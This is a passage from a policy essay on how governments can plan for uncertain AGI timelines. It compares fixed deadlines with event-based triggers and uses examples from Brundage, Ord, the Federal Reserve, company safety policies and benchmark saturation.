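The deadline could still be useful. A diplomat who wants a framework by November 2027 can work backwards and see that governments need a draft by the summer, and so a drafting group by the spring. Anyone can also check in November 2027 whether governments have agreed the framework, which would not be possible if they had only promised it "in due course".

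But Guterres was asking for a commitment, and no state has yet made one. His wording also varied. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he told reporters at the close of the summit that he wanted states to "begin discussions" on a framework, a request that a single meeting would satisfy.

Some commitments are triggered by an event instead of a date. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop others starts when the model is ready, so it works the same way whether that happens in 2027 or 2035.

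What happens when the time is up also matters. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord said he would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium continues until society decides to lift it. Suppose one country pauses development until 2030, another imposes a moratorium, and both schedule a vote for that year. If both legislatures are deadlocked, development restarts in the first country and stays banned in the second. Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire, for example by leaving many developers just below the forbidden threshold with a growing stock of chips, ready to race if the ban ends.

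### The case that timelines are overrated

Much of what governments should do about AI may not depend on when AGI arrives. Brundage (2022) argued this in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* while working on policy at OpenAI. He listed work he thought people should do as quickly as possible on any plausible timeline, such as assessing the risks of AI systems more rigorously, improving coordination between developers, and getting serious regulation started. He agreed that the right actions would differ if AGI were one year away rather than a hundred, but thought they were mostly the same across a more reasonable range.

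He drew partly on his own experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew about work under way. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare very much. Somebody still had to examine each new system, including for risks he thinks nobody could have anticipated, and explain the problem to people who had ignored the forecasts.

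Brundage connects this with David Collingridge's dilemma about governing technology. Early on, people don't know enough to act well, and later the technology is hard to change. Collingridge recommended acting in small, reversible steps. More forecasting would supply some of the missing knowledge early, but Brundage thinks people overestimate how much. He also thinks timeline research has already made its most valuable contribution by showing that AGI this century is a serious possibility.

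One campaigner for an indefinite pause in advanced AI development goes further, arguing that a plan which has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. The campaigner has also seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for faster and worse ones, because they assumed that work finished after the median date for AGI wouldn't count. That is a mistake whatever the median is, since there is an even chance that AGI arrives later. But the campaigner's argument fits a pause better than it fits most plans, and even the case for a pause depends somewhat on dates. If dangerous AI were fifty years away, stopping now would give up decades of benefits for little extra safety.

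In the discussion of Brundage's *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, one reader pointed to projects that could absorb a philanthropist's whole budget, such as funding a preferred AI company. The reader argued that if the chance of powerful AGI within ten years doubles, it is worth spending twice as much on something that would help only in that case. Brundage replied that he would now mention this as a prominent counterexample. Another reader noted that a technology needing 30 years to take effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. A safety researcher wanted better timeline estimates to choose which technical problems to work on, and guessed that a quarter to a half of the field would say the same.

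Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasting. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* lists assessing and forecasting AI progress among his research interests. He has written that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is urgent. His example was Covid, which arrived after many warnings that countries were unprepared for a pandemic. The need to show urgency is a political reason for forecasting, and it adds to the temptation to publish early dates.

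### When the date changes the decision

Brundage and his critics could both be right about different decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and, if it is ready in time, averts a loss of 20. If p is the chance that waiting would leave it too late, waiting has an expected loss of 20p. It is therefore worth starting now if:

20p > 1, or p > 5%

A forecaster who puts p at 20% and another who puts it at 8% disagree considerably about AI, but both should start now. A third, at 3%, should wait. If the safeguard cost 3 units, the break-even chance would be 15%, and the forecaster at 8% should also wait.

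| Chance that waiting is too late | Expected loss from waiting | If the safeguard costs 1 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | Start now | Start now |
| 8% | 1.6 | Start now | Wait |
| 3% | 0.6 | Wait | Wait |

An official considering the cheaper safeguard has no reason to pay for research into whether the correct figure is 20% or 8%, but might well pay to find out whether it is 8% or 3%.

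Suppose the safeguard takes three years to build, and the choice is between starting now and starting in two years. Starting now makes a difference only if AI arrives between three and five years from now. If it arrives earlier, the safeguard won't be ready either way, and if it arrives later, there is time to wait. The chance that waiting is too late is therefore the chance that AI arrives in that two-year window, not the chance that it arrives soon. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and about 20% within five, which puts about 10% on the window, so he should start now. Someone who gave it a 90% chance within three years, and only 2% for the following two, should instead look for a cruder safeguard that can be ready sooner.

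The 5% rule also assumes that waiting saves the whole cost. If people will need the safeguard eventually, waiting only postpones most of that cost. Waiting might still save, say, 0.3 units, because people would learn enough to avoid a bad design. The break-even chance then falls to about 1.6%, and even the forecaster who puts the chance at 3% should start now. Collingridge's dilemma comes down to comparing the value of what people would learn by waiting with the loss from being late.

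The estimated loss can matter more than the timeline. If someone thinks AI could cause a loss of 2,000 units instead of 20, the original break-even chance falls to 0.05%, and almost no forecaster would be confident enough to wait. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this reasoning to justify nearly any amount of precaution. They add that bad or premature regulation also has costs, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody pursues. These costs are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that never happened. A plan may look right on every timeline only because its author assumed a very large loss and a small cost.

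Some policies are good or bad depending on when transformative AI arrives. Brundage said he would reconsider if he saw realistic examples of this, and Ord has since offered two. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggests that American restrictions on chip exports may backfire by 2035, because they give China a reason to build a better chip industry of its own and 13 years to do it. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the restrictions, but was focusing on shorter timelines. He also told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away. A government can't avoid these choices by picking policies that work on every timeline, because neither of these does.

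### Planning for three years and for a hundred

Ord's own distribution is about as wide as a useful one can be. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months.

He expects two bad responses from policymakers who hear this. Some will choose whichever date suits them, since the experts can't disprove it. He compares them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who hears there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year and carries on as if there were none. Others will wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only crude, hurried measures will be possible.

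Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may have focused on it too much, since many of the most valuable things they could do, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department, take years to pay off. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called "AI governance", a phrase Ord didn't understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

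He uses a book to show how much the risk of finishing too late reduces the value of a long project. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of coming first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, a three-year project keeps 90% and a twelve-year project about half. A twelve-year project that would otherwise be three times as valuable as the three-year one is still the better choice, by 1.5 to 0.9. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the book would keep less than half its value. The date matters mostly as a discount on a project's value, and the discount may be too small to change anyone's plans.

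Ord adds that safety work is worth more now because so few people are doing it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases.

International agreements also take a long time to work out. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were giving up nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord told Wiblin that people come up with ideas like this after thinking about a problem for a long time, and that many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on it.

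Ord recommends that individuals specialise rather than prepare for every date, as long as the community as a whole covers the range. One reader of *Broad Timelines* still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. Another doubted that working on short timelines is harmless if AI turns out to be far away, because AI companies also use early dates to justify building more powerful systems, on the grounds that AGI is coming anyway and careful developers should be in front. This is a serious objection to hedges that might make AI arrive sooner, such as founding another leading AI company, but not to preparing an emergency plan for 2028.

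Ord also worries about how people will react if a named year passes without transformative AI. Forecasters may intend the year as a median, but he thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. They may then dismiss the forecasters and anyone associated with them. In the version of 2035 he describes, people concerned about AI have lost much of their influence just before they need it, because so many years have passed without the changes they talked about.

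A missed deadline is less damaging than a failed forecast. If there is no global framework by November 2027, people can blame governments for being slow without concluding that AI was never dangerous. Forecasters can also protect themselves by saying in advance how likely it is that the predicted event won't happen that year, though newspapers may leave out that probability.

### Acting on events

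Another approach is to stop planning around dates. The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, recommends giving up on reliable predictions, keeping several scenarios in mind and making whichever decisions leave the most options open. This is sensible for someone choosing a degree, but governments often have to give up one option to keep another. A country that keeps the option of banning advanced AI open until 2035 may lose the option of leading its development.

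Sarma and colleagues make more specific proposals. They want governments to treat AGI forecasts as military planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend triggers, observable events that would make a government reconsider its plans. Their examples are an AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Different policies would respond to different kinds of evidence:

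| Policy | What it should respond to |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | A dangerous ability that developers or testers have demonstrated, even before release |
| Support for research and skills | Nothing: it should continue steadily on any timeline |
| Help for displaced workers | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity |

Even the last of these needs preparation. A government can wait for job losses before paying more unemployment benefit, but passing the laws and building the systems to pay it may take years. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to put both in place before job losses trigger the payments. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text under their direction.

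Central banks have tried both dates and conditions. In 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least until the middle of 2015. That December it replaced the date with a condition, promising to keep them there at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5% and expected inflation was no more than 2.5%. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in the spring of 2014, sooner than the Fed had expected, partly because many people had stopped looking for work, so the figure was no longer quite the measure the Fed had intended. By then the Fed had already dropped the threshold in favour of a broader judgement, and it didn't raise rates until December 2015. The date it had discarded turned out to be a better guide to when rates would rise than the unemployment figure.

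AI companies use conditions in their safety policies, which name dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and describe the stronger protections a model with each ability would need. Anthropic introduced such a policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted similar ones. Anthropic's first policy combined a condition with a date by requiring new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. In May 2025 the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, though it had not established this. This was a good use of a condition, since waiting for proof would have defeated the purpose. But the companies write the thresholds they must obey, and they can remove a risk from the list, as OpenAI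 did with persuasion.

Conditional forecasts can make either approach more useful. Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance of an AI accident that would cost 20 units, and an official is considering inspections that cost 1. To decide, the official also needs a forecast of the chance if inspections go ahead. Cutting it to 12% would save 1.6 units on average, which justifies the inspections, but cutting it only to 18% would save 0.4, less than they cost. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because so few of them help with this kind of question.

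### How triggers fail

A trigger tied to a test score stops being informative once AI gets nearly everything right. The best scores on MMLU doubled between 2020 and 2023, but later models have clustered in the high 80s, too close together to show which is better. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was well below expert level. By September the best score was 94%, so a government using FrontierMath to gauge AI's reasoning would have needed a new test within months.

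High scores can also be false alarms. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing text 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues recommend private tests that change regularly, which would help with this problem.

Triggers based on real work are harder to game, but people may not agree on whether AI has met them. They could disagree, for example, about whether AI has automated more than half of AI research. Claude's share of Anthropic's code was more than 90% by September 2026, but writing code is only part of research, and "substantially automated" could mean many things. AI companies have the best data, but they may not want to publish figures that could lead to regulation. A trigger that depends on AGI itself would be even worse. Kelly imagines leading researchers still disagreeing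 in five years about whether AGI has arrived.

Even a clear signal may not lead to action. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues note that policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these milestones. They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. This is reasonable, but if a signal only obliges officials to reconsider policy, those who don't want to act can still do nothing.

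The hardest problem is choosing how early a trigger should go off. Flood planners face a simpler version. Suppose a city needs higher walls by the time the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and the walls take 20 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise another 10 centimetres during the work, so the city must start when the rise reaches 50 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, it must start at 30. The planners have replaced a date with a measurement, but they still have to predict how fast the sea will rise. It rises slowly enough for them to correct mistakes. England's Environment Agency plans London's flood defences this way, and reviews the timing as its estimates change.

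The speed of progress matters far more with AI because that progress is exponential. Suppose a country needs protections in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours, and that preparing them takes two years. The task length that should trigger preparation depends on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles.

| Doubling time | Doublings during two years of preparation | Start when AI can do tasks of |
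|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 40 hours |
| 6 months | 4 | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 2.5 hours |
| 3 months | 8 | 38 minutes |

By January 2026, the best model could do five-hour tasks about half the time. At METR's recent doubling time of a little over four months, the time to start had already passed. A planner who expected task length to double only every year would still have been waiting. Two people who agree to ignore dates and watch the same measurement can therefore still disagree about what to do, because they expect different rates of progress, which is also why they disagreed about AGI timelines.

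Shorter preparation makes the trigger easier to choose. If the country could put its protections in place in six months instead of two years, the triggers for the fastest and slowest rows would be 40 hours and about 113 hours, which differ by less than a factor of three instead of 64. A government could cut the time needed after the trigger by training inspectors, drafting laws and agreeing in advance who has the authority to act, and it can begin that work without choosing among the forecasts.

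A fixed date can also back up a trigger that fails. A law might require a review when AI completes a month-long project or on 1 June 2028, whichever comes first. The review would happen even if the test of that ability had become useless or a company had kept its results secret. If nothing important had changed by then, the legislature could set another date without having made a false prediction.
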